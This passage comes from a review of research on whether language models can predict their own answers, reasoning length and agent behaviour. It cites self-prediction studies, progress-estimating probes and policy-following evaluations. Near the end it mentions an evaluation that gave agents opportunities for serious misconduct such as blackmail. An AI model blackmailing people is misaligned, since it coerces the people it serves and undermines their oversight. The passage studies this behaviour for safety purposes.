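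*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) reached a more favourable conclusion. Models were asked to reply immediately, without written reasoning, to questions about their own behaviour. For instance, they had to name the fifth word of the answer they would give to a question, or predict which option they would choose in an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it. The models predicted their own behaviour better than other models predicted it, by a margin that would arise by chance about 2 per cent of the time. But when asked to name a later word in its answer, the best model was right only about 60 per cent of the time.

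The two studies are compatible because they test different kinds of prediction. A model asked to predict a word of its next answer can begin to work out that answer internally, which gives it an advantage over other models even if it has no general knowledge of itself. But answering a single question doesn't involve computing how often the model gives in across hundreds of conversations. Blandfort and Pawar offer a similar explanation for the narrow gains from training.

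The result on dilemmas may not require self-knowledge either. When GPT-5.2 was asked to predict, without reasoning first, what it would choose after reasoning, its predictions were closer to its eventual choices than its immediate answers to the dilemmas were. To find out why, Naphade and colleagues studied a smaller model and found that asking for a prediction spread its attention more widely over the text. They suggest that this leads to a more careful analysis of the dilemma. If so, the model gets closer to its later answer by thinking better about the question.

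### Longer runs and agents

A model's conclusions are clearly harder to predict at the start of a run when the question is harder for the model. The effect of length is less certain, because hard questions also produce long runs. Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2026), in *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, studied length directly by trying to predict how far along a run is. They divided each run into ten equal parts and trained probes to tell which part a token came from. The best probe was right 35.9 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. On runs of more than 16,000 tokens it was right only 21.2 per cent of the time, but the lack of runs that long in its training may explain much of the drop.

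Researchers also trained models to report how far along they were as they reasoned. On mathematics problems, the best model was off by about 16 percentage points on average, compared with about 25 for always reporting 50 per cent. The errors generally grew with the length of the run. Part of the difficulty is that when a model picks tokens at random, different continuations from the same point can have very different lengths.

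An AI agent also receives results from its tools or from other people while it works, so its starting question alone does not determine its run. Scalena and colleagues did not test agents, and they note that a long task may have no single final answer for the model to commit to.

Blandfort and Pawar tested agents in two evaluations that required them to follow a policy. Even after reading the opening situations, the models predicted their own behaviour with correlations of only 0.11 and 0.22. The average behaviour of other models was also a poor guide, with correlations of 0.38 in one evaluation and −0.09 in the other, compared with 0.83 for how well models answer questions in different academic subjects. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that about 97 per cent of the reliably measurable variation in following the policy was specific to each model, compared with about 4 per cent for answering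 the academic questions.

In another evaluation, agents had opportunities for serious misconduct such as blackmail. The best predictor was to invent similar scenarios and run the model on them, which took more compute than any other method in the study. Its correlation was 0.56 in that evaluation but averaged only 0.14 across all nine.
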